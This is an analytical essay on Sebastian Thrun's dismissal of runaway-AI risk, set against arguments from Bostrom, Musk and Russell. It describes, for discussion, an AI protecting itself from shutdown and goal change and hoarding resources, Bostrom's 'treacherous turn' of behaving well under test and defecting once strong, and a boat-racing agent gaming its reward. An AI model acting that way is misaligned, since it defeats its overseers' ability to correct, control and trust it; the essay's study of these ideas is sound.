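# Sebastian Thrun's dismissal of existential risk from superintelligent AI

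## Who is Sebastian Thrun, and what has he said about the danger of AI?

Sebastian Thrun is a German-American computer scientist and entrepreneur who led Stanford University's winning team in a 2005 race for robot cars and then started Google's self-driving car project. Since at least 2016 he has argued publicly that people worry too much about runaway AI, meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself, so quickly that people lose control of it. He usually grants that this could happen but calls the chance remote, and he prefers to talk about AI as a tool that makes people stronger.

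### A career spent building AI

Thrun came to AI through robots. As a graduate student in Bonn, he designed RHINO, a robot that could explore an unfamiliar office, map the floor and find litter. It had no arms, so it could only announce a plan to clean up, according to *Teaching tomorrow*, a September 2015 profile in *The Economist*'s Technology Quarterly. He moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 1995 and to Stanford in 2003.

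DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was by then planning a desert race for driverless cars. In the first attempt, in 2004, the best entrant covered seven miles of a 150-mile course. *Sebastian Thrun and his positive faith in technology* (Heuer, 2021) calls October 8, 2005 a date for the history books. That day, Thrun's modified Volkswagen, Stanley, covered 132 miles in under seven hours and won. Thrun later told Lex Fridman, in the late 2019 podcast episode *Sebastian Thrun*, that most rivals had tried to build better hardware. His team reasoned that a person could already drive the course in a rental car, so they should build a replacement for the driver instead. Stanley's speed control was copied from human drivers.

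Thrun tells the next part of the story at his own expense, most fully on Sinovation Ventures' 2017 panel *The Future of AI*. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, asked him to build a car that could drive itself on all the streets of California. Thrun, as the world expert, replied that nobody could do it. When Page asked for the technical reasons, Thrun went home, couldn't find any, and took the job. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin picked about a thousand miles of very hard roads, and a small team drove all of them autonomously in about 15 months.

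He has also been too optimistic. On the same panel he said that self-driving cars could arrive "basically in a year", but more than two years later he told Fridman that no team had yet been gutsy enough to send one out with nobody inside. Driverless cars did arrive later. *Sebastian Thrun on the next wave of AI* (Heuer, 2026) reports that Waymo, which grew out of his Google project, had driven 100 million fully autonomous miles by July 2025. Thrun has now erred in both directions when forecasting his own speciality, which is a reason for caution about his forecasts on subjects further from it.

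At Google he also founded Google X, a laboratory for long-shot projects. Back at Stanford, he supervised the AI work that he cites most often after the cars. His students trained a program on 129,000 images of skin conditions and compared it with 25 board-certified dermatologists. In most cases it matched or beat them, as Thrun and Anderson (2017) recount in *What AI is-and isn´t*, an onstage conversation between Thrun and TED curator Chris Anderson. Thrun described a mole that a famous dermatologist had first judged harmless but the team's phone app flagged as melanoma, which a biopsy confirmed. He then warned the audience that flashy results are easy to get. He wanted clinical tests before any release, because someone might trust the app, skip the doctor and be harmed by its mistake. So he does take harm from AI seriously, at least when a trial can measure it.

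In 2012 Thrun left full-time work at Google to found Udacity, an online school for technical skills. Google put $4 million into one of Udacity's courses, according to MIT Technology Review's *Uber for Education* (2015). Udacity both teaches AI and uses it. Thrun told Quartz in 2017 that its software suggests corrections to human graders, who accept or discard them. He later ran Kitty Hawk, an air-taxi company that Page co-financed, and started Cresta, whose software prompts call-center staff while they talk to customers. In August 2026 he named his newest company, Dulo, at the end of a keynote to robotics engineers. *Sebastian Thrun is building a stealth robotics startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that Dulo promises "foundation models for hardware design" on its bare website. Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many uses.

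Thrun has built and sold AI for his whole working life, so he knows how the systems work and has a financial interest in how the public feels about them. He benefits from public calm when he sells AI, but he also sells retraining, which benefits him when people fear for their jobs. When Fridman asked whether he worried about job losses, Thrun began his answer by inviting anyone concerned to visit Udacity's website.

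### The terms

Machine learning means having a computer infer rules from examples instead of having programmers write them. Thrun compares ordinary software to a kitchen recipe millions of lines long, in which an engineer has to foresee every contingency. He gave Fridman the example of a homework exercise from Udacity's course on self-driving cars, in which students write a program that finds the lane in a camera image. Engineers used to write rules for this, such as that lane markings are white, and then had to account for different shades of white, sunlight, and bends in the road. The students instead mark the lane by hand in an hour of driving footage and have the computer work out what the marked places have in common. Thrun said that within 24 hours, beginners had lane finders as good as the best commercial ones.

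A lane finder is narrow AI, a system trained for one kind of task, such as playing Go or reading skin images. General AI would be a single system able to handle most intellectual tasks, including ones it was not built for. A superintelligence would be an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text and can write, program and answer questions across many subjects.

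An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Heil and von Wendt describe it similarly in a German interview about uncontrollable AI, as a threat to humanity's existence or at least a lasting and severe limit on its potential to develop. Runaway AI is one possible cause. In the usual scenario, somebody builds a general AI that gets good at improving its own design and reaches superintelligence before anyone can react.

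In the statements below, Thrun talks about doomsday scenarios, a threat to humanity, and machine superiority. He doesn't use the terms "existential risk" or "superintelligence," so applying them to his views takes some interpretation, and they sometimes fit only loosely.

### The statements in order

Thrun's most considered statement is *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an article he wrote with Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Nearly everything else comes from interviews and stage appearances, including a Vanity Fair summit, which TechRadar covered in *Former Google VP thinks AI will improve humanity*, and a conversation with the insurer Swiss Life. The Swiss Life piece gives his age as 53, so it dates from about 2020.

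| Date | Occasion | Subject | Thrun's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Profile, Technology Quarterly | Machines and human work | "Machines will eventually outsmart people in every dimension." |
| June 2016 | *Fortune* article, Schmidt and Thrun | Catastrophe | "Do we worry about the doomsday scenarios? We believe it's worth thoughtful consideration." |
| 2016 | Vanity Fair summit, TechRadar | Self-driving cars | "outpace all of us because they can learn faster" |
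| April 2017 | TED, Thrun and Anderson | An AI that rewrites its own code | "I would say this is a possibility, but it's a very remote possibility." |
| 2017 | Panel, Sinovation Ventures | Linking brains to computers | "eventually, machines will become smarter and smarter" |
| 2017 | Interview, Quartz | Elon Musk's warnings | "portray AI as a threat to humanity, for one it isn't" |
| Late 2019 | Podcast, Fridman | Machine superiority | "I don't think that we're gonna see this in my lifetime." |
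| About 2020 | Interview, Swiss Life | People losing charge of AI | "other than maybe in crazy Hollywood science fiction" |
| November 2021 | *Think:Act* magazine, Heuer | Robots replacing people | "Technology has always done one thing: It made us stronger." |
| February 2026 | *Think:Act* magazine, Heuer | People and AI at work | "look at AI not as a replacement per se, but as an enhancement" |

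OpenAI released ChatGPT, the program that made large language models famous, in November 2022, so only the last of these comes after it.

### The 2016 article in *Fortune*

Schmidt and Thrun published their article on June 28, 2016. They begin with the victory of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, over the champion Lee Sedol that March, and with everyday uses of AI in fraud detection, web search, translation and farming. They then complain that people they don't name have fanned fears of AI and called for urgent measures against a hypothetical dystopia.

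Schmidt and Thrun reply that people once thought the Kodak camera would destroy art and that electricity was too dangerous. They argue that those fears subsided once millions of people had the technology and its developers worked openly and together. They expect fears of AI to subside in the same way, and they expect AI to free people from menial work as the agricultural revolution freed them from picking crops by hand. They imagine devices that would let anyone recognize every person they have met or speak any language. Their model of the future human is Sedol, who lost to the machine but understood Go more deeply for having played it and became a better player.

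This is decent evidence that people tend to panic about inventions, but much weaker evidence that the fear of runaway AI is one of those panics. Schmidt and Thrun chose two cases in which the worriers were wrong. The fear of runaway AI also differs from the fear of cameras because it concerns a machine that could improve itself.

In a short passage on catastrophe, Schmidt and Thrun allow that doomsday scenarios deserve thought, but observe that the AI of the day does well only at narrow, repetitive tasks with many training examples. They add that no researcher wants to be part of a science-fiction dystopia, and that the right course is to get to work instead of panicking. They write that Google and many other companies were already doing rigorous research on AI safety, including how to ensure that people can interrupt an AI system whenever they need to and how to make such systems robust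 to cyberattacks.

The first example is a bigger concession than its cheerful tone suggests. If engineers need rigorous research to make sure that people can interrupt a system, then a working off switch isn't guaranteed, and keeping control is a real technical problem. The remark about what researchers want supports the argument less, because accidents can happen even when no one wants them.

The rest of the article is about openness. Google had released TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning systems, for anyone to read and modify, and Schmidt and Thrun hope that shared code will help the best minds "control and improve AI". They also want a diverse range of people around the world to build it, and mention a new Google research group in Zurich. They end by saying that their excitement far outweighs the hypothetical, long-term concerns, but they don't say how likely they think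 the bad outcome is, or how bad it would be. The article doesn't show which sentences are Thrun's and which are Schmidt's, though Thrun has since repeated most of its themes on his own. Schmidt also chaired the parent of the company whose safety research they were praising.

### How firmly he holds the view

Thrun's statements don't become steadily more or less confident over time, and the earliest is the gloomiest. In 2015 he told Technology Quarterly that machines would outsmart people "in a short amount of time", and that his mission at Udacity was an attempt to delay what AI will eventually do to us. He was talking about work, although a machine that outsmarts people in every dimension would, taken literally, be close to a superintelligence. His examples were professional drivers and journalists, and his remedy was cheaper education, which would make little sense as a response to an existential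 threat.

Even so, the 2015 forecast is hard to reconcile with what he told Fridman four years later, that general intelligence was really far away and that he did not expect to live to see machine superiority. Perhaps he meant in 2015 that separate machines would overtake people at one skill after another, with no single machine ahead in everything. He doesn't explain the difference in either interview.

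Thrun's two most sharply contrasting answers came within a single year. At TED, Anderson put the runaway scenario to him twice, and both times Thrun conceded that the chance exists, adding the second time that he didn't want to downplay it. To Quartz, he denied that AI is a threat to humanity. The TED answer deserves more weight because it was a direct reply to a scenario that Anderson had spelled out. Thrun made the denial in passing, in an answer about competition with China that led to a complaint about regulators, and Quartz condensed and edited the interview. In his reply to Swiss Life, which falls between the two, he saw "no reason" why people would stop being in charge, but allowed a "maybe" for Hollywood.

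"Remote" can mean unlikely or far off. Thrun mainly meant unlikely at TED and far off when talking with Fridman, but an event can be decades away and still probable. He also doesn't give a probability in any of these statements. People might call both a one-in-fifty chance and a one-in-a-million chance "very remote" in conversation, but few would treat them alike if everyone's life were at stake.

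Thrun is more willing to talk about misuse. In PBS's *Sebastian Thrun*, from about 2017, he says every technology comes with risks and a "possibility for abuse", and gives a kitchen knife as an example. That danger comes from the people using the tool, which fits his picture of AI. After 2020 he mostly stops talking about runaway AI. Heuer asked him in 2021 about robots taking over people's work, and in 2026 about how companies should use AI. In 2023 the insurer ERGO recommended a half-hour German video interview with him. ERGO's *Computers are learning to program themselves* lists the interview's subjects as self-driving cars, diagnostic apps, air taxis and where AI is headed in the near and medium term.

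## Why does he think runaway AI is a remote possibility?

Thrun gave his reasons most fully at TED in April 2017, when Chris Anderson pressed him. He argued that AI had succeeded only at specialized tasks and that nobody had made much progress on general AI. In other interviews he has also said that AI is a tool like any other, and that people have been afraid of useful inventions before.

### The exchange at TED

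According to subtitles on VoiceTube, an English-learning video site, Anderson asked Thrun to imagine a computer that can rewrite its own code. It makes many copies of itself, each with a different and perhaps random change, and tests which does best at some goal, such as an intelligence test. Even a moderately good program could try a million versions, keep the best one and start again. In his scenario, everything is fine on Thursday evening, but by Friday morning "things have gone crazy".

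Thrun called runaway AI a very remote possibility and cited AlphaGo as an example. The program had played against itself and learned new rules, which Thrun considers a way of rewriting code. Yet nobody had worried that AlphaGo would take over the world. "It can't even play chess," he said.

Anderson objected that this was a single-domain system. He mentioned a computer that could nearly pass a university entrance test. It didn't understand text as people do, but it could absorb all of it and perhaps find more and more patterns of meaning. He asked whether a different kind of runaway could occur as such systems broadened. This was fairly close to the path that large language models later took. Thrun answered that this was where he drew the line. He granted that the chance exists but again called it remote, and said he was thinking instead about AI that makes people 10 or 50 times as effective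 at repetitive work.

The comparison with AlphaGo is weaker than it sounded on stage. When a program like AlphaGo trains, it adjusts the numbers inside its network to get better at picking winning moves, but its goal, network design and training procedure stay as the engineers left them. Anderson's program could change those too, so each round of changes might make it better at finding the next. It's fair to call the self-improvement of 2017 tame, but AlphaGo is weak evidence about a kind of self-improvement it didn't have.

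### Specialized systems

Thrun's main reason was that every AI success so far had been "extremely specialized" and had depended on massive amounts of data. AlphaGo couldn't drive a car, and a self-driving car couldn't even control a motorcycle. He had just shown a film of Udacity's car driving itself 33 miles from Mountain View to San Francisco, past 133 traffic lights. To prepare the car, the team drove that road 20 times and trained it on the recordings.

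His other regular example is the skin cancer program from *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017), a *Nature* paper with Thrun as last author. His figure of 129,000 images is right. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* gives the total as 129,450, with 376 used for the comparison with doctors. It gives the number of dermatologists as 21, where Thrun said 25, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

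The accuracy figures are less impressive than the TED version. In sorting images into three broad groups, the program was right 72 percent of the time and the clinicians 66 percent. With nine groups, the program scored 55 percent and the clinicians 54 percent. The program matched the doctors, but both were often wrong. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* adds that the team never released its data, so outsiders could not reproduce the result.

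None of this weakens Thrun's point about specialization, which he makes carefully. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an interview with Lange in a German university magazine, he said that the computer was not as clever as a dermatologist and that his team had copied one very repetitive skill.

The line about chess was soon outdated, though. TED released the talk on November 30, 2017 (TheTVDB, *Sebastian Thrun and Chris Anderson*, 2017). Within a week, the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind published *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which presented AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that played chess better than any human. AlphaZero used one method to learn Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

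AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and random play. For each position, its neural network estimates how promising each move is and predicts the result. A search uses those estimates to look ahead and choose a move. After each game, training adjusts the network to better match the search's move choices and the game's result, and the improved network plays the next games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of this training, and later played a 100-game match against it without losing a game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong.

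Thrun could still argue that each game needed its own training. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each one, on 44 million practice games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, so the copy that mastered chess had learned nothing about Go. All three games also have exact rules and a clear result, which lets a computer generate unlimited practice games. Driving in traffic and diagnosing skin disease don't have such exact rules.

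But Anderson was worried about where the methods might lead, and on that question AlphaZero counted against Thrun. The best chess programs before it contained decades of hand-tuned expert knowledge, and adapting them to another problem took a great deal of human work. AlphaZero replaced that work with hours of computing. It also needed no human games to learn from, so the need for data was less of a limit than Thrun had implied. Thrun himself had told the TED audience that "it's the same methodology" when he moved on from AlphaGo to the students who had taught a car to steer. A general method for producing narrow systems is not general AI, but it is closer to general AI than "can't even play chess" suggests.

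Thrun knew the problem firsthand because he had written NeuroChess, a program that learned chess. In *Learning to Play the Game of Chess* (1995), he reported that it won about 13 percent of its games against GNU-Chess, a conventional program, and played "incredibly poor openings". He thought it unclear whether this kind of learning, which works backward from the final result, would ever produce good ones. A little over twenty years later, AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the most popular human openings by itself, using a different learning method and far more computing power. Thrun's doubt was reasonable given the machines of his day, and he had correctly named limited training time as another basic obstacle.

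### No progress on general AI

Thrun said at TED that there had been almost no progress on general AI, by which he meant a machine you could ask to invent special relativity or string theory. He hadn't seen any real progress on creativity either. The advances had all come in repetitive work, such as searching legal documents, drafting contracts and screening chest X-rays.

This was a fair description of AI in early 2017. But calling runaway AI "remote" also assumes that a field with little progress today will have little progress for a long time, and Thrun's own history of machine learning is a counterexample. He told the audience that the field was about 60 years old and had not had much success until recently. Neural networks had been around since the 1980s, but computers and data sets had only recently become big enough. When he wrote his thesis on machine learning, he said, computers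 were as big as a cockroach brain. A skeptic who predicted little progress each year would have been right for decades before the breakthrough came. Progress toward general AI has since followed the same pattern, with large language models.

He was also much bolder about other technologies. Later in the same talk he said that people had invented only one percent of the interesting things, that experts had once ruled out flight, and that nobody today could be sure a person will never beam from here to Mars. It's hard to see why he should give teleportation the benefit of the doubt but not general AI, especially since he had once assured Larry Page that a self-driving car was impossible.

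### Shovels and kitchen knives

In his interview with Swiss Life, Thrun called AI "a better shovel" and said that it is still people who dig for gold with it. The interviewer replied that plenty of smart people worry that the shovels may end up in charge. Thrun answered that machines have exceeded us for a long time, and that people are still in charge even though nobody can run as fast as a car or shout as far as a phone can reach. He made a similar point about his kitchen knife when he spoke to Görlach in *If we use AI well, then we will become much smarter*: "The person decides whether to act ethically."

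The comparison to a knife works well for the skin cancer app, because a doctor takes a picture, reads the result and decides whether to order a biopsy. It works less well for a driverless car, where the passenger picks the destination and the software makes every decision on the way.

Machine learning adds a further difficulty, which Thrun himself has explained. Its appeal is that nobody has to write the rules. He told Fridman that a system watching experts at work can pick up things that they can't put into words. If so, the people using it can't fully say what it has picked up, and it may not be what they wanted. His chess program NeuroChess is a small, harmless example. It often moved its queen to the center of the board in the first few moves, which is usually a mistake. It had studied grandmasters' games, in which a queen in the center tends to go with winning because grandmasters put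 her there only when it is safe. The program learned the correlation but not the reason for it, so it made bad moves even though Thrun wanted it to win and nobody meant any harm.

A knife can't go wrong in this way. Thrun could reply that people still decide whether to build such a system, where to use it and when to switch it off. That is true of everything he has built. But Anderson was asking whether it would stay true of a program that rewrites itself overnight, and calling the program a tool assumes that it would.

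### Fears that faded

At TED, Thrun said that people readily admit past inventions did them good but don't apply the same rule to the future. His example was the steam engine. He imagined arriving at a farm 300 years ago with a small engine in his pocket, while Anderson worried about what would happen if a machine milked the cows. The *Fortune* article's examples were electricity and the Kodak camera.

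Thrun's comparison of AI to earlier technologies has some force as an answer to fears about jobs. Thrun told Görlach that almost all Europeans once worked in agriculture and that fewer than 2 percent do now, and few of their descendants want to go back. But fear of electricity faded because faulty wiring killed people one house at a time, and the survivors could find the fault and change the wiring. The comparison applies to AI only if its failures are also small enough to leave survivors who can fix them. We can also look back only on inventions that we survived, so the historical record could not contain the kind of case that worries Anderson.

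Nuclear weapons are a much better comparison, and Thrun has used it. He told Fridman that the United States had dealt with more dangerous technology than self-driving cars: "We have nuclear weapons and we keep those safe." This is at least a technology whose worst failure nobody could repair. But governments kept the weapons safe through secrecy and strict control of materials, nearly the opposite of the openness that the *Fortune* article recommends.

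Thrun is not consistent about how far to trust comparisons with the past. He told Lange that people can think by analogy or from principles, and that analogy is simple and comfortable but doesn't lead to innovation. Nobody could have got from horses to cars that way, he said. He doesn't seem to have applied this objection to his own comparison of AI with steam engines.

### Cars that learn from each other

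Self-driving cars are the best case for Thrun's optimism because there are numbers to support it. Schmidt and Thrun wrote in 2016 that people learn mostly from their own mistakes, so drivers keep repeating each other's. When one self-driving car makes an error, they said, all of them learn from it, and new cars are "born" with everything earlier cars had learned.

Waymo's cars have driven 100 million miles, and every car in the fleet can benefit from all of them. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 8,000 years to cover that distance. A bad update can also reach every car, but on the road this sharing is clearly a strength.

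In his 2026 interview with Heuer, Thrun said that Waymo had driven those miles and "has never harmed a person". Taken literally, that is too strong, because Waymo's own public safety data include crashes in which people were hurt, often because another driver hit the Waymo car. The company claims that such crashes happen less often than they do with human drivers. Perhaps Thrun meant, more narrowly, that no Waymo car had been to blame for an injury.

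He also called the cars "measurably and clearly safer than human driving". How well this can be measured depends on the kind of accident. On American roads, 100 million miles of driving results in dozens of injuries and about 1.2 deaths on average. A fleet with far fewer injuries over that distance is almost certainly safer in that respect, because dozens of events are enough to compare. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have about a 30 percent chance of driving 100 million miles without killing anyone. A record of that length therefore provides fairly little evidence about fatal crashes, and better evidence would require more miles.

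The cars became safe because people learned from each failure, but that process can't work for a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again. Suppose an AI project had a 2 percent chance each year of ending in such a catastrophe. It would still have about an 82 percent chance of running for ten years without one, and during those years its record would look exactly like that of a perfectly safe project. Small failures could still give useful warnings if they came from the same defects that would cause the large one.

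As an engineer, Thrun understands very well that some failures have to be prevented in advance rather than learned from afterward. He told Fridman that building a car to handle 90 percent of driving takes a weekend and 99 percent perhaps a month, but that the last 1 percent would still mean a fatal accident every week. He also described the bolt that holds a helicopter's blades, known as the Jesus bolt because if it breaks, you die. He had designed his own aircraft, Heaviside, so that no single break would be fatal. It had eight motors and could take off and land on seven. In these interviews he never says what would provide similar protection if an AI began to run away.

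Liability has the same limit. Thrun told Heuer that liability regulates companies well, because a company that has to pay when its cars kill people will work out for itself whether they are safe enough. This is sensible for robotaxis, but after an existential catastrophe there might be no one left to sue and no court to hear the case.

### The 5 percent bet

In 2018 Thrun praised Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, for trying to build general AI. He called the attempt "enormously important" and thought it worth making even if it had a 5 percent chance of success.

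This is consistent with what he said at TED. Runaway AI requires general AI, so if general AI is unlikely, runaway AI is even less likely. But Thrun's case for Altman is that a small chance of an enormous gain deserves serious effort, and by the same reasoning so does a small chance of an enormous loss. Most of his reasons for doubting the danger, such as the narrowness of existing systems and the lack of progress toward general ones, are equally reasons to doubt the benefit. To treat the two differently, he has to claim that AI will remain a tool under human control even if Altman succeeds, which becomes harder to defend as the system becomes more general.

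## Where does he disagree with Musk, Bostrom and Russell?

*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, makes the best-known argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom's argument is mostly about what would happen once somebody built such a machine, while Thrun is calm mostly because he thinks it is far away, so the two disagree less directly than you might expect.

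### Bostrom's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Once a machine is roughly as capable as a person, its abilities could rise very quickly, and the first superintelligence might have no rival.
2. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.
3. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.
4. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals is therefore dangerous by default, because it would compete with people and probably win.

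Bostrom (2012) had already defended the two claims about goals in *The Superintelligent Will*. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could have a lot of that skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on an island or calculate digits of pi. He thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

The pi machine also shows why almost any goal leads to the same few subgoals. It can calculate more digits next year only if it still exists, so it has a reason to protect itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would stop calculating pi. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would produce more digits. IEET, a technology think tank, singles out this unlimited pursuit of resources in its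 account of the book as the subgoal that conflicts with human interests.

Thrun disputes that anyone is close to starting this process. But Bostrom's argument is about what would happen if such a machine were built, so it applies equally to one built in 2030 or in 2130. If Thrun is right about the timing, people still have to solve the problem, but they have more time to do it, which helps a lot.

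He doesn't discuss the claims about goals in these interviews. He came closest in the Swiss Life interview, when he said that systems should be efficient but should also respect core values such as individual freedom. That is a mild version of Bostrom's point that a system can be competent without having good values. Thrun's remedy was to train programmers to build systems that guarantee privacy and data protection. This works when programmers know how to write the value into the system, but Bostrom worries that for most human values they don't.

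Thrun could have drawn on a stronger objection here. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test whether machines with randomly chosen desires would converge on Bostrom's subgoals. He found some such tendencies, including one toward preserving the machine's existing desires, but concluded that they only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. There are therefore serious doubts about this part of the argument even if general AI is not far away.

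Bostrom also anticipated the use of self-driving cars as evidence that AI is safe. In a passage from the book, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which automated vehicles have fewer accidents as engineers make them smarter. People draw the lesson "The smarter the AI, the safer it is," and they have good data for it. Researchers then test a much more general machine in a closed environment, where it behaves well, and release it. Bostrom calls what follows a treacherous turn. A weak machine cooperates because that serves its goal, and it stops when it is strong enough not to need to.

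It is hard to know what evidence could count against a theory in which an AI's good behavior is not reassuring. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a debate in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks made roughly this complaint to the writer Sam Harris, telling him, "This is something you have made up." The complaint is fair against any detailed story of a takeover, but it does little to support the inference from safe cars to safe superintelligence, which Bostrom had described and rejected years before Waymo's record existed.

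### The refrigerator and the dishwasher

At TED, Thrun said people confuse what AI has done with an "overlord threat", in which AI becomes conscious. He said he didn't want to walk into his kitchen and find that the refrigerator had fallen in love with the dishwasher and let his food get warm because he hadn't been nice enough. "I wouldn't buy these products," he said, according to VoiceTube.

Bostrom's argument depends on whether a machine picks effective actions, not on whether it feels anything. A chess program, for example, can take your queen without disliking you. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Vinding quotes in *Consciousness*, explicitly leaves open whether the machine has experiences.

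Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the same point with an analogy in The Film Collaborative's AI documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018). He said that people who build a road through an anthill don't hate the ants, which are just in the way.

A small real example already existed when the film came out. Metz describes how OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The program collected points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Nobody would call it conscious or rebellious, but it pursued points in ways its makers didn't want. The refrigerator could go wrong in the same way. If its maker told it to minimize the electricity bill and forgot to mention the food, it would switch itself off and let the food get warm, even if it had no romantic feelings.

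Thrun is partly right, because films have taught people to picture the danger as a machine that wakes up angry. He complained at TED about Steven Spielberg's contribution to this, and even Metz explains Musk's fears by pointing the reader to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Bostrom is just as impatient with this habit. He cites old science-fiction magazine covers that showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, which assumed that an insect would be attracted to the same things as the artist. He and Thrun agree that there's no reason to expect human emotions in a machine. Thrun finds this reassuring, but Bostrom points out that it also removes any reason to expect human kindness.

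Thrun's remark about not buying such products is also a real argument, since companies want customers and customers don't want products that disobey them. But it applies only to faults that appear before the sale or soon after. A treacherous turn would appear much later, after the product had sold well for years.

### Musk's warnings

Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Metz reports that in 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which studies existential risks, and helped found OpenAI. On a podcast covered by Motherboard, Musk described a superintelligence that reprograms itself around the clock, on millions of computers, to become smarter. He also worried about what people would tell it to do. If they asked for human happiness, it might keep everyone on a permanent supply of dopamine and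 serotonin.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, reports that Musk put the chance of AI "going bad" at 10% to 20% while he was raising billions for xAI, his own AI company. Musk at least gives a number, which Thrun never does, but "going bad" could mean anything from a serious accident to extinction. Musk's dates also deserve some skepticism, because he said "We have five years" in the 2018 film and no superintelligence appeared in that time.

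In 2017, Thrun told Quartz that "colleagues like Elon Musk" were wrong to portray AI as a threat to humanity, and that such talk might slow progress in the United States by encouraging regulators. Quartz had asked him about an AI race with China, whose government had just made AI a national priority. Thrun wanted the United States to stay in first place and double its efforts to invest.

These are two separate complaints, since a warning can be bad for American industry and still be correct. Thrun also said that regulators would be dealing with something that "hasn't even yet unfolded its full power". That is a decent reason not to write detailed rules yet, but it makes his flat denial of a threat harder to justify, since nobody can be sure that an unknown power is harmless. The warnings did not have the effect he feared. Musk kept making them, and in 2026 Thrun told Heuer that the United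 States was "obviously" leading in AI.

Musk has not replied to Thrun, as far as these sources show. In February 2018 he did reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had said that Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the threat. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018) quotes Musk's answer that humanity was in deep trouble if even Pinker didn't understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car, and general AI, which would have vastly more computing power and an open-ended goal.

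The reply applies to Thrun when he uses cars to reassure people about AI in general, but not to everything he says. He knows that narrow and general AI differ, since his main reason for calling runaway AI remote depends on that difference. But he doesn't apply it when he offers cars as reassurance. If a car can't take over the world because it is narrow, then its good behavior is little evidence of how a more general machine would behave.

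Thrun and Musk both appear in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which Musk paid to make free online for a weekend, but they never discuss each other's views in it. Thrun speaks twice, first to say that self-driving cars can improve people's lives. Later he says that our ability to stay current is "insanely limited" compared with the machines we build, and that Uber and Lyft drivers will have to find something new to do. The filmmakers have him talk about cars and jobs, and leave superintelligence to Musk, Russell and others.

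Thrun and Musk agree on more than the Quartz interview suggests. Thrun told Fridman that Tesla's Autopilot makes him a safer driver. Both also like the idea of connecting brains to computers. Musk says in the film that people will have to merge with AI or be left behind, and he has started a company, Neuralink, to build the connection. Thrun promised his TED audience that they would love having an implant that supplied any information they wanted. But Musk sees the implant partly as a defense against AI, while Thrun sees it simply as a better tool.

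In 2026 Thrun praised Musk as a builder. When Heuer asked whether Europe could still catch up in AI, Thrun pointed to Musk's chatbot Grok, which had become a top contender within a few years. "It didn't take that much work," he said. He meant this as encouragement, but if a newcomer can catch up so quickly, any safety measure that depends on the leading companies being careful has to cover newcomers too.

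### Russell's change of mind

Metz also reports a common way of dismissing Musk. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument". Stuart Russell doesn't fit that description, because he is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-wrote the textbook from which much of the field learned AI.

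Russell once held a view close to Thrun's. The first edition of the textbook, in the mid-1990s, ended with a chapter on what would happen if AI succeeded. In an interview published in January 2026, he said he had thought at the time that dangerous systems were very far away and that researchers would find ways to prevent the risks as they became visible. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. There was still no real road map to general AI, but he could see that one might be taking shape. He had no good answer to how people would stay in control, so he began to work on one. He doesn't like being called a skeptic, and says that an engineer who keeps reactors from exploding isn't a skeptic about nuclear power.

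Russell looked at much the same field as Thrun and, without any dramatic result to prompt him, decided that general AI was less safely distant than he had assumed and that learning to control it might take as long as building it. Thrun never says in these interviews how long he thinks it would take to make a general AI safe. Without that estimate, we can't tell from "far off" whether it is too early to start working on safety.

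In the film, Russell gives a historical reason to distrust long forecasts. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read about it the next morning and soon worked out the principle of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell thinks that three or four breakthroughs of that size might be enough for superintelligence. Fusion power is an example on the other side, since it has been a few decades away for most of a century. Rutherford's case shows that an expert's claim of no progress can quickly become outdated, but not how often that happens.

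Russell's case also doesn't depend on general AI being close. In January 2026 he put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs arriving before investors lost patience at only about 25 percent. Thrun might have readily accepted a similar estimate, but they would still have disagreed about how to respond to it, because Russell thinks a one-in-four chance of building something nobody can control is intolerable.

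### Rules and liability

Thrun told Swiss Life that his greatest worry about AI is that society will declare it a danger too early and destroy its chances through "rash regulation". He accepts some regulation, but told Heuer that it should come "when it's clear what the abuse is", and complained that Europeans discuss regulations and risks when they should be starting a Manhattan Project for AI.

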